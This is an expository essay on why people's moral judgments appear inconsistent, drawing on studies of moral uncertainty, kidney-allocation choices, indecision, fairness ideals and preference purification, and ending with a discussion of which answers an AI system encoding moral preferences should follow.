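Moral uncertainty can also produce steady answers that form a cycle. Nissan-Rozen imagines someone who is certain that the true ranking of three options is transitive but doesn't know which ranking it is. Suppose Ruth gives a third of her confidence to each of these rankings:

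- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

She is then two thirds confident that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. If she always picks the more probable answer, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A however often the researcher asks. Her choices would look like firm, intransitive preferences, even though she rejects every intransitive ranking.

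Nissan-Rozen doesn't think her beliefs are irrational. He compares them to beliefs about a lottery, where a person can reasonably believe that each ticket will probably lose while being certain that one will win. He makes the same point about three claims he finds plausible: that diverting a runaway trolley to save five people is permissible, that pushing a man in front of it is not, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two. They can't all be true, but he can be two thirds confident in each.

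Ordinary probability limits this defense. At most two of the three claims can be true, so a person's confidence in them can't coherently add up to more than 200 percent. Someone who is 90 percent confident in each exceeds that limit, with a total of 270 percent. For Ruth's three patients, the limit is the triangle inequality, with confidence in place of choice probability. Asking people how sure they are can therefore help distinguish reasonable uncertainty from contradiction.

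Ruth still has a problem if she acts on each comparison separately, because her choices will be intransitive. Nissan-Rozen thinks that if she has time, she should look for more arguments or reconsider the ones she has, since she knows that at least one of her three comparative beliefs is false.

### Two rules for acting under moral uncertainty

Someone who is morally uncertain can pick the answer most likely to be right, follow the moral theory they find most credible, or maximize expected choiceworthiness. The last means choosing the option with the highest average value across theories, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this approach for cases in which the theories' values can be compared. The numbers below are invented.

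| Moral view | Ruth's confidence | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for a parent outweighs ten extra years of life | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| Only years of life count | 40% | 0 | 20 |
| Expected value | | 6 | 8 |

The first rule tells Ruth to choose A, and the second tells her to choose B because more is at stake if the less likely view is true. A researcher would be wrong to infer from her choice of B that she thought B had the better claim.

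According to Theisen, most philosophers in this debate have abandoned the first rule, including some who used to defend it. The second rule requires a common scale for the two views, but it is hard to say what would make an error about years of life twice as bad as an error about family care.

Whichever rule she follows, Ruth will keep giving the same answer as long as her confidence in the first view stays at 60 percent. If her confidence moves between 60 and 70 percent, she will always choose A under the first rule but will switch between B and A under the second, because the two options have equal expected value when she is two thirds confident. So if two people follow different rules, the same small change in belief can make only one of them seem to waver.

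Theisen raises a similar problem about the compromises in the war study. Someone who chose a moderate amount of bombing may have been sure it was right, or may have compromised because she was unsure whether to protect civilians or soldiers. The study recorded only what people chose, so its results don't show which was the case.

### When neither option is better

All of this assumes that one patient has the better claim and Ruth doesn't know which. But perhaps neither does. If their claims are equal, any improvement to A's claim should make it better than B's. Suppose A would gain ten years and one month from the transplant instead of ten years. If Ruth still thinks that A's claim is no better than B's, and she is right, then the original claims were not equal, even though neither was better.

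Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed influential versions of it. Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, while Chang prefers to say that they are "on a par", a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. The two conclusions have much the same effect on Ruth's choice between the patients, because on either one neither patient has the better claim, and a small improvement doesn't change that.

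The weak point is the assumption that Ruth is right about the extra month. If one patient has the better claim but she can't tell which, the month should make her only slightly more confident that A has the better claim, so she would hesitate just as before. Chang therefore uses examples in which ignorance seems unlikely, such as someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better. Ignorance is harder to rule out in a moral case.

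Choices between two patients are unlikely to show whether a person applies a fixed ranking imprecisely or finds the patients incomparable. With the weights used earlier to illustrate close calls, an extra month would raise the chance that Ruth picks A from 55.0 to 55.2 percent, and a survey would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect that difference.

If the patients are incomparable, Ruth can pick different ones on different days without making a mistake, because neither choice is worse than the other. But a series of such choices can go wrong. Suppose the hospital has assigned the kidney to A, who would gain ten years and one month. An administrator offers to move it to B, and Ruth agrees because B's claim is no worse. He then offers to return it to A, though the delay will reduce A's gain to ten years. She agrees again because this is no worse than giving it to B. Each choice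 was permissible alone, but the result is plainly worse than if she had left the kidney with A, because A has lost a month of life and nobody has gained anything.

Ruth can avoid this by refusing any option that is clearly worse than one she has already given up. This policy violates Gustafsson's principle that a choice should depend only on the outcomes still open. But the principle is less convincing here than for cyclic preferences, because Ruth can keep the kidney with B without giving up anything she thinks better. With cyclic preferences, sticking to a plan required her to act against her preference at the time.

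The kidney survey doesn't create this danger, because no question starts from the result of an earlier one. Varying choices could still be objectionable in a hospital, for a different reason. If Ruth gave kidneys to seven patients like A and three like B on a whim, the patients who didn't get one could complain that she had treated similar cases differently. She would have a better answer if she had followed a fixed rule or held a lottery.

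### Offering people a coin toss

Researchers can learn more about indecision if they let people decline to choose. One way is to offer a coin toss, but people might want one for several reasons.

| What Ruth thinks | If A would gain one more month | If she may toss a coin between the original patients |
|---|---|---|
| One patient has the better claim, and it is probably A | She becomes slightly more confident in A | She picks A, because a toss would lower her chance of being right to 50 percent |
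| Their claims are exactly equal | She picks A | She doesn't mind tossing |
| Their claims are incomparable | She still favors neither | She doesn't mind tossing |
| A's claim is slightly better, but B deserves a chance too | She still wants a toss | She would rather toss than choose |

The last row describes a concern for fairness. According to *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026), many theories that judge acts by their consequences recommend always choosing the better outcome, even if only slightly better. A lottery instead gives people with equally strong claims an equal chance, and someone who chooses it for that reason isn't undecided.

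In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could flip a coin instead.

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% | 17% | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If people who wanted the coin had no leaning either way, splitting their answers evenly between the patients should reproduce the first group's result of 83 percent for the more popular patient. An even split gives that patient only 77 percent, and McElfresh and colleagues ruled out chance as the explanation for the gap. To match the first group, about 71 percent of the coin answers would have to go to the more popular patient. This estimate assumes that the groups were otherwise alike and that offering the coin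 changed nobody's preferred patient.

Many of the people who chose the coin therefore probably leaned toward one patient. That is hard to explain if they all thought the claims were equal or incomparable and picked at random when forced to choose. It also suggests that they wanted something besides the best chance of being right. They may have cared about fairness or not wanted to be responsible. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral decisions did not want to "play god." The vote counts can't distinguish between these motives.

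To study the reasons for indecision, McElfresh and colleagues turned several of them into mathematical models. In one, people are undecided when the patients seem nearly equal. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the patients' scores and λ is a threshold, the three answers receive these scores:

- patient A: *u*(A) − *u*(B)
- patient B: *u*(B) − *u*(A)
- coin: λ

A random error changes each score, and the person gives the answer with the highest resulting score. If Ruth gives A 2.2 points and B 2.0, and her threshold is 0.5, she flips the coin 45 percent of the time, picks A 33 percent and picks B 22 percent. If A is three points ahead, she picks A 92 percent of the time and flips the coin 8 percent.

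In another model, people are undecided unless one patient is far enough ahead on every feature. The two models make different predictions when one patient would gain thirty more years than the other but has one fewer dependent. In the first model, Ruth chooses that patient if the overall lead is large enough. In the second, she may still want a coin toss because the other patient is ahead in one respect. Further models describe people who won't choose when both patients seem undeserving, or when both seem very deserving.

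The second model comes closer to incomparability, but a person can refuse to choose between options with different advantages simply because weighing them is unpleasant. McElfresh and colleagues link the first model to Chang's idea of parity. That is misleading, because parity, as Chang describes it, doesn't mean that one option is better by too little to notice.

The models also show how a forced choice can turn indecision into inconsistency. McElfresh and colleagues assume that an undecided person who must choose either reconsiders until she settles on a patient or picks at random. In the close-call example, Ruth would choose A about 60 percent of the time if she always reconsidered and 55 percent if she always picked at random. Either way, a survey without a coin-flip option would record wavering, though she might have asked for the coin nearly half the time if it had been offered.

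*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used data from earlier kidney surveys to compare people with AI language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 14 choices between patients, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority. When each model answered the same questions 60 times, between 0.2 and 6 percent of its answers went against its own usual choice. The models also rarely chose a coin toss when they could. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack the variability of human judgment. But the human figure measures disagreement within a group, while each model's figure measures changes in one system's answers. The comparison shows that one model can't stand in for a varied population, but it doesn't show that individual people are less steady than the models.

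### Feeling torn and skipping the question

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer measured indecision in dilemmas about sacrificing one person. In half of their scenarios, the sacrifice would save five lives, so the rule against killing conflicted with the aim of saving more people. In the other half, the sacrifice would achieve something trivial, so both the rule and the aim counted against it. Participants could skip a scenario if they were undecided.

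In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's model, someone who notices a conflict either resolves it or skips the question. If consequences influence her with strength *C* and rules with strength *N*, she resolves the conflict in favor of consequences with probability *C*/(*C* + *N*). With strengths of 0.3 and 0.6, she would follow consequences a third of the time. This is one possible explanation of why a person gives different answers to the same question. But Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer estimated the strengths from answers to different scenarios, so the probability could reflect differences between the scenarios as well as changes within a person.

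One of their experiments shows that skipping is a poor direct measure of indecision. They told about half of 1,013 participants that it was better to answer than to skip, and that people typically skipped at most 10 percent of such scenarios. They told the rest that skipping was better than answering by mistake, and that people typically skipped at least 25 percent. The first group skipped about 2 percent of the scenarios with a conflict, and the second skipped about 13 percent. Yet both groups felt about two points more torn, on a seven-point scale, in these scenarios than in the others. The instructions changed people's willingness to express indecision more than they changed how much conflict people felt.

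Another experiment required some of its 605 participants to answer and let others skip. In cases of conflict, participants who had to answer and approved of the sacrifice, or of whatever action the scenario proposed, were about as likely to feel mainly torn as mainly confident. Confidence was more common among those who gave the same answer when they could have skipped. Forced answers therefore include some that people would rather not give.

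Feeling torn still doesn't show what a person believes about the options. Ruth could be torn because she doesn't know which patient has the better claim, because she thinks their claims are incomparable, or because she is sure that A should get the kidney but hates to refuse B. The last case is a problem for the view that moral uncertainty is just ambivalence, because Ruth would be torn without being uncertain. In this experiment, though, uncertainty and feeling torn usually went together, with a correlation of about −0.7 between ratings of confidence and of feeling torn.

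### Giving people a second chance

If inconsistent answers are mistakes by people's own standards, people should want to correct them when they get the chance. *Fallible but improvable*, a study from a 2026 conference, tested this with 1,313 people, who judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent, but in the first round people rated them differently 62 percent of the time.

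Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, and another saw each pair together. A third group also saw their own earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. The researchers added up the differences between the two ratings in each of the five pairs, for a maximum of 25 points.

| Second round | Total difference before | Total difference after | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
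|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Both cases together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| Both cases together, with a question about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

The percentages in the last column probably overstate the improvement. If people's ratings varied at random, some pairs that differed in the first round would match in the second by chance. But chance would also make some matching pairs differ, so it can't explain why the total difference fell, or why it fell more when people saw the cases together. The extra question about consistency brought no clear further benefit.

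These results fit the idea that people often fail to notice inconsistencies they would want to remove. They are weaker evidence about whether people were uncertain at first. Someone who was 55 percent confident in a rating could easily change it, but so could someone who had relied on a careless shortcut. Seeing two similar cases side by side may also have led people to think the researchers wanted matching answers. And a person can remove an inconsistency by changing the better judgment to match the worse one.

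Even when people saw both cases together, they left a quarter of the inconsistent pairs unchanged and made 7 percent worse. Admitting an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but some kept an inconsistency they had admitted, and others reduced one without admitting it. Those who kept different ratings may have been stubborn or unsure which one to change. They may also have seen a moral difference between cases that the researchers considered equivalent.

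## Differences between people and variation within one person

A survey can give contradictory results even if every respondent is consistent. Most surveys on moral questions ask many people a few questions each, and researchers then pool the answers. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a study of logical reasoning, explains that researchers can usually get only a few responses from each participant. Pooling makes up for this, but it assumes that the participants don't differ from one another.

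### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

Suppose Ruth sits on a committee with Omar and Lin, and each of them has a fixed ranking of three kidney patients.

| Person | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Omar | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Lin | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although no member's ranking contains a cycle. This is Condorcet's original paradox, in which the cycle comes from combining the rankings of different voters, whereas the cycles in Ruth's own choices came from different values or occasions. In a large population where everyone held one of these three rankings, the majority's answers would form a cycle unless at least half the people shared the same ranking.

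Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, point out that these errors arise at the population level, so large samples, better data and repeated studies can't detect or repair them. Pooling also explains why the war study's simulated people, assembled from different participants' answers, violated GARP so often.

Pooling can also hide inconsistency. If half a population had cyclic preferences and the other half had preferences that cycled in the opposite direction, the cycles would cancel out in the totals. The same could happen with one person whose preferences reverse from day to day.

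Research on individual decisions routinely pools data across people, as Regenwetter (2008) notes in *Behavioural social choice*. In 2016, Davis-Stober and colleagues suggested that pooling might explain violations of rationality reported in an experiment on perception. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), who had reported the violations, replied that it did not. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested each of its 28 participants separately, so pooling can't be the reason their choices fit transitive models.

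### Disagreeing with oneself and with others

The kidney experiments show that people differ in their choice probabilities for the same pair of patients. If everyone had the same probability, two answers from one person would differ as often as answers from two different people. On the three hard pairs in the second experiment, between 28 and 47 percent of all answers went to the less popular patient, so answers from two people chosen at random would differ about 40 to 50 percent of the time. Two answers from the same person differed only about 20 percent of the time.

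The statistical models that Boerstler and colleagues built from participants' choices extend this comparison to every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two models predicted the same choice, with the artificial rule that never changes as a benchmark.

| Models compared | Average agreement, first experiment | Average agreement, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
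| One person's separate sessions | 81% | 80% |
| The unchanging rule's separate sessions | 88% | 89% |

At face value, people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more often than they agreed with strangers. Boerstler and colleagues considered this gap surprisingly small. A second, simpler type of model gave higher agreement in both comparisons but a similar gap of about five points.

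Much of the apparent variation within a person is estimation error. Models of one person's sessions disagreed on about 20 percent of pairs. Models of the unchanging rule still disagreed on 11 or 12 percent, so more than half of the disagreement could arise without any change in the person.

The comparison also overstates how similar different people are. Boerstler and colleagues compared people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, which gave the models up to ten times as much data and averaged out much of the noise. Agreement would have been lower with models trained on one session per person. If each session's model made errors independently and equally often on every pair, agreement between different people in the first experiment would fall from 75 to about 66 percent, and the gap between that and agreement within one person would grow from 6 points to 15. This correction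 is probably too large, since errors are most common on close pairs, where models of different people already tend to differ.

Agreement also varied widely around the averages. In the second experiment, the models of the two most similar participants agreed on 96 percent of pairs, while those of the two least similar agreed on 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. Each participant's average agreement between their own sessions was at least 63 percent.

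### Moral judgments as samples

Moral judgments clearly vary more between people than within one person, but both kinds of variation might follow the same pattern. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) treat each moral judgment as a sample from a distribution that represents the person's values. Asking someone the same question again would be like drawing another sample. They wondered whether everyone is sometimes a little more conservative and sometimes a little more liberal.

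Surdina and Sanborn used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to care mostly about the first two, while conservatives also give considerable weight to the other three. Eighty psychology students answered the questionnaire six times in one sitting of 20 to 25 minutes. They answered with a slider, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer from memory. Surdina and Sanborn excluded 14 students who failed attention checks.

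Students differed from one another much more than a single student's answers varied between rounds. When a student's ratings changed, harm and fairness tended to shift together, and so did loyalty, authority and purity. Surdina and Sanborn argue that simple noise in the answers would not have produced these two groups, so the students' values must have varied too.

This grouping matches a familiar difference between liberals and conservatives. If students had been moving back and forth along the political spectrum, their ratings of harm and fairness should have risen when their ratings of the other three concerns fell. In the statistical model that did best, however, the two groups of concerns varied independently. Another model showed a strong negative relationship between them, but it had the worst score of the first three models on a measure that balances fit against complexity. (The paper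 describes this score as lower, which would make it better, but the reported number is the highest of the three.)

Boredom could also explain the grouping. A student who got bored with questions about chastity and obedience might have rated all of them lower in one round without caring any less about either. Surdina and Sanborn suggest that variation within individuals may account for much of the evidence for moral foundations theory, which comes from comparing people. That seems doubtful, because their own students differed from one another much more than each student varied. In the most plausible version of the sampling view, each person draws from their own distribution, which is narrower than the population's.

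### Three ideas of a fair share

An average can hide disagreement within a group. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) designed an experiment in which three common ideas of fairness conflict. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each to invest. A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. Each student then proposed how to divide the resulting income with another student.

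Suppose Ruth invests 200 kroner, which quadruple to 800, and Omar invests 100, which double to 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide.

| Fairness ideal | Ruth's fair share | Omar's fair share | Average fair offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: divide everything equally | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian: divide in proportion to what each chose to invest | 667 | 333 | 500 |
| Libertarian: each keeps what he or she produced | 800 | 200 | 500 |

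If Ruth and Omar are both libertarians, she offers him 200 kroner and he offers her 800. If both are strict egalitarians, each offers 500. The average offer is 500 either way, so a researcher who looked only at averages couldn't tell the two groups apart.

Real offers are harder to interpret because people also want money for themselves. The average student offered 27 percent of the income, and 31 percent of offers were zero. Cappelen and colleagues therefore assumed that students balance fairness against gain, which leads to this formula:

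amount kept = fair share + (weight on money ÷ weight on fairness) × total income.

A student who cares little about fairness keeps much more than her fair share, up to the whole amount. The researchers compared offers across situations with different investments and rates of return, and estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. These percentages are rough, with standard errors of seven to nine points, but leaving out any of the three ideals made the model fit much worse.

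The students kept 73 percent of the income when the ideals conflicted and 71 percent when all three required an equal split, a difference that chance could easily produce. If they had simply adopted whichever ideal paid them best, they should have kept more when the ideals conflicted than when they agreed, since that choice could have justified an extra 9 percent of the income on average.

The experiment is better evidence of disagreement in the group than of settled values in any individual. Cappelen and colleagues assumed in their model that each student has one ideal, and they treated the remaining variation as random. Each student made only two proposals, and 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the ideals required, so they couldn't tell which ideal a given student held. A student who seemed egalitarian that day might have held a libertarian ideal a week later.

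Similar disagreements exist around the world. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries make decisions about bonuses for real workers. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The view that people should keep what they gain by merit but not by luck was most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit*, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance.

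### Whether reflection brings people together

If people disagreed about fairness only because they hadn't thought about it, asking them to reflect should bring them closer together. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, tested the effect of reflection on 320 people in Germany who each decided how much money they and another person would get. Each made 36 choices, including these two:

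| Choice | Keep the existing payoffs | Pay 10 tokens to change them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 110 for the chooser, 120 for the other person | 100 for the chooser, 204 for the other person |
| Second | 90 for the chooser, 180 for the other person | 80 for the chooser, 96 for the other person |

Someone who wants the largest total will pay in the first case but not the second. Someone who wants equality will pay only in the second, even though this destroys 84 of the other person's tokens. A selfish person will not pay in either case.

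Some participants stated which option was "morally right" in each of the 36 choices before they knew who would be choosing and who would only receive. They saw these answers again when they made their real choices. Among participants who knew nothing about other people's choices, this reflection raised the average sacrifice from 37 tokens to 71. It also made their choices vary more, with the standard deviation rising from 33 to 44 on a scale running from equality to the largest total. Men moved toward the largest total and women toward equality. Telling participants what most earlier choosers had done made no clear difference to either result.

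Kurschilgen explains this with a model in which each person compromises between money, the behavior of others and a moral ideal. If two people differ only in their ideals, then

gap between their choices = (weight on ideals ÷ total weight) × gap between their ideals.

Suppose two people's ideals are 100 tokens apart. If their ideals get a fifth of the weight in their choices, those choices will be 20 tokens apart. If reflection doubles that share, the gap will double to 40, even though neither person has changed her mind about what is right, because self-interest, which had kept their choices similar, now has less weight.

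The paper's title therefore goes slightly beyond its evidence. Reflection made participants' behavior more varied, but Kurschilgen couldn't check whether it did the same to their moral opinions, because only the reflection groups stated their opinions. Those opinions varied even more than the choices that followed, with standard deviations of 52 and 40 respectively.

This is some evidence that the disagreement was sincere. Kurschilgen excluded the 54 people whose choices violated GARP, so erratic choices don't explain the disagreement either. But the participants reflected alone for a few minutes and never had to answer an objection. People who want equality might be less willing to destroy someone else's money after hearing the case against doing so.

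### Whether disagreement is evidence of rationality

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* advises policymakers to work with "extreme heterogeneity compounded with individual uncertainty" rather than assume that many people disregard moral principles. Part of this is clearly right. Consistent people who disagree with each other can produce contradictory answers across a population, so such answers are poor evidence that its members are irrational.

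Disagreement between people doesn't show that each of them is rational. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lin all believe that a kidney should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. Ruth wrongly thinks that obese patients gain nothing from a transplant. Omar keeps reading "years on the waiting list" as years of life gained. Lin assumes that patients with children live longer because they have more to live for. Each could give steady, transitive answers while constantly disagreeing with the others. A researcher who saw only their choices would conclude that they had different values, when in fact they share the same value and each make a different mistake in applying it.

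Faulty shortcuts can also produce different but repeatable verdicts about the same patients. Two people who both ignore small differences in severity, for example, may disagree about which differences are small. If everyone had the same ranking and made the same kinds of random errors equally often, people would disagree with themselves as often as with others. The kidney data rule this out, but lasting errors that differ from person to person remain possible.

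False beliefs probably don't explain the disagreement in the Norwegian experiment, because everyone knew how much each student had invested and earned. Opinions about real policies are harder to interpret. *Fairness Across the World* found that attitudes to redistribution depend on both views of fairness and beliefs about where inequality comes from. Two people who agree that only earned wealth is deserved may want very different taxes because they disagree about how much wealth is earned.

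Self-interest is another possible source of error. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer countries, and richer people within countries, are more likely to accept inequalities that reflect merit. Rich people may be persuading themselves that they deserve their money. But people who believe in merit may also work harder and become richer, or people may learn from their own success that effort pays. The Norwegian experiment avoids this difficulty because chance determined who got the higher rate of return. If students had favored whichever ideal suited their own rate, a model that ignored this should have predicted the two groups' offers badly, but it predicted both fairly well. This suggests that self-interest did not greatly distort the students' ideals, though it may have a much stronger effect when a lifetime's wealth is at stake rather than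 a few hundred kroner.

Nitsch (2022) found that measurements of how rationally individuals chose had low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 people in total. Someone who looks more rational than others in one session may not in the next. This is a reason to doubt that we can identify the rational people first and then take only their disagreements seriously. Excluding people after one test could remove many who would have done better on another day.

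The philosopher Thomas Mulligan distinguishes two ways to understand political disagreement. It may be a conflict between values in which neither side is wrong, or it may result from errors in a shared search for the truth. Ruth, Omar and Lin's disagreement is plainly the second kind, because they could resolve it by checking the facts about their patients. A strict egalitarian and a libertarian who know exactly who invested what have no such facts left to check. Either might be mistaken about fairness, but both could answer consistently for years, so even a perfect test of consistency would not show whether either was wrong.

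## Whose values, and which of a person's values, a decision procedure should respect

The researchers who tested 28 people's moral choices in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* advise policymakers to reconcile people who differ greatly and are individually uncertain, rather than assume that many of them disregard moral principles. To get from transitive choices to this advice, we need several premises:

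1. Most people's moral preferences are transitive, as the participants' seem to have been.
2. People with transitive preferences are following moral principles.
3. The preferences a survey records are ones people would stand by.
4. Those preferences ought to influence policy.
5. There is a fair way to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

The evidence that people's judgments are transitive is fairly good, though it comes from a small sample and from options the researchers chose. But transitive judgments can still be unprincipled, as when an official ranks patients by wealth. People also might not stand by their survey answers, because the wording of a question and the method of asking it can change them.

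Even preferences that people would stand by don't determine what anyone should do. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, illustrate this with a fitness app. A company can survey people to predict which features will sell without taking any view about what is right. But a public insurer deciding whether to pay for the app with compulsory contributions needs what Rogowski and John call a "normative bridging premise," a reason why people's preferences should affect the decision.

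The most familiar reason to respect people's values is that people are usually better off when they get what they want. That hardly applies to Ruth, who gains nothing whichever patient receives the kidney. She might instead have a right to a say because she lives under the rules for allocating kidneys, or her judgment might be evidence of who has the better claim. Neither reason makes transitivity the test of whether to respect her values. Citizens with cyclic preferences still have the right to vote, and consistent judgments can still be wrong. Transitivity matters in practice because a procedure that needs a ranking from each person can't use the answers of someone who doesn't have one.

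### Five ways to read one person's answers

Suppose Ruth's ten answers came in the order A, A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, B, and a hospital committee wants to know her view.

| Rule | Result for Ruth | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | A | She has one ranking and sometimes misapplies it |
| Latest answer | B | She changed her mind for a good reason |
| Average | 70 percent for A, 30 percent for B | Her values are unsettled and every answer is sincere |
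| Answer after reflection | Whatever she decides after reviewing all ten | She can work out or settle what she values |
| Answer corrected for bias | Depends on which answers the committee blames on bias | Something she would call irrelevant swayed her |

If Ruth really ranks A higher but makes errors 30 percent of the time, her latest answer has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, while the most frequent of her nine answers has only about a 10 percent chance. But if she changed her mind for good after her sixth answer, her most frequent answer would be the view she had given up.

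Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day wants to spread medical resources equitably across hospitals and the next day wants to treat as many patients as possible. Neither answer is more frequent, and the later one deserves no more weight unless something relevant happened overnight. Researchers who surveyed the doctor only once would not detect the conflict.

Averaging can mean giving A a 70 percent chance of the kidney, or averaging the priorities behind Ruth's answers. Suppose that on Monday she cares only about dependents, and on Tuesday only about years of life gained. Patient X has three dependents and would gain 5 years, Y has none and would gain 30, and Z has two and would gain 20. Ruth puts X first on Monday and Y first on Tuesday. If the committee gives both days equal weight and treats one dependent as equal to ten years, Z comes first with 40 points, ahead of X with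 35 and Y with 30.

Z might be a good compromise, since Ruth ranked it second on both days, but the committee would be attributing to her a ranking she never expressed. Rogowski and John raise a similar objection to averaging across a population, because the result may be a set of preferences that nobody surveyed holds.

Asking Ruth to reflect seems more respectful. Rogowski and John cite the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed relying on the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, had considered everything carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. They object that such preferences are hard to measure, and that deciding which preferences need correcting is itself a value judgment.

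The statistician Leonard Savage gave a famous example of reflection, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Savage considered two choices between imaginary gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million

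Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 in the first choice and a chance of $2.5 million in the second, which together violated his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would determine the prizes. In the first choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 whichever option he takes, and in the second they pay nothing either way. Only the first eleven tickets matter, and for these both choices offer the same two options. He can have $500,000 on all eleven, or nothing on ticket 1 and $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11.

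This gave Savage a reason to answer both questions the same way, but his theory didn't tell him which answer to change. Ruth may be in the same position after reviewing her ten answers. If she then settles on A, the committee has good reason to follow her, even if she has formed a new preference rather than discovered an old one.

### Correcting answers for bias

Sometimes nobody can ask the person to reflect. Infante and colleagues describe a case from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about medical risks. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose estimating how far the patient misjudged probabilities and how much more weight the patient gave to losses than to gains. The doctor then works out what the patient would have chosen without these distortions.

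The case for correction is strong here because the doctor must do something, and following the raw answers could mean choosing a treatment because of how the survey happened to describe it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend correction more generally, on the grounds that what matters is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that preferences can be mistaken because they resemble judgments.

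Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification. They accept it for some choices, such as when a customer picks the more expensive of two tariffs for an identical energy supply. But many choices have no independent standard like price. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who already owned one wanted $7.12 to sell it. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us which figure is wrong.

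Their main objection is that there may be no true preference beneath the errors. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has all the relevant information, reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still have no way to determine which matters more. If so, he makes no mistake in reasoning when he takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and correcting all of Joe's errors would not reveal a fixed preference.

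If a rational person had to rank the two anyway, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and there would be little reason to call it Joe's. Infante and colleagues argue that supporters of correction implicitly picture each person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The researchers see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent.

A supporter of correction can appeal to the person's other attitudes without supposing that he contains an inner agent who reasons perfectly. If Joe regrets the cake every time and wants to eat better, that is evidence against his choice. But this works only where the other attitudes clearly favor one option. Hausman himself accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to him, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach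 they criticize.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more cautious method. They would count a preference only if it holds when irrelevant features of the choice change, and otherwise treat the person's ranking as incomplete. They would also consider discarding choices made when something impaired the person's reasoning. If Ruth picked A under one wording and B under another, the committee would record no preference between them instead of guessing which answer was real.

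This method suits moral judgments well, but deciding which features are irrelevant is partly a moral question. A researcher who "corrected" Ruth's reluctance to push a man in front of a trolley would be replacing her moral view with another. The safest corrections remove only influences that the person herself would reject.

### Which answers an AI system should follow

Some researchers want to build people's moral preferences into AI systems, such as those that help allocate organs. Keswani and colleagues ask what such a system should do when a person's answers change. They point out that the stakes are higher than for a film recommender, where following outdated preferences only leads to disappointing suggestions.

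Their answer depends on why the person changed. If Ruth came to rely on fewer features because she was tired, the system should follow her earlier answers, because she was considering all the information when she gave them. If she had worked out what mattered to her, it should follow the later ones. If she keeps using many features and her answers keep changing, her preferences may not have formed yet, so the researchers could ask more questions and wait. Or she may prefer to judge each difficult case afresh, in which case the system could follow her current preferences and show her where her answers to repeated questions conflict.

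Existing methods can give more weight to recent choices, which assumes that recent changes are improvements, or make a system less sensitive to stray answers, which assumes that variation is mostly noise. A person's choices alone usually can't show which assumption is right for them.

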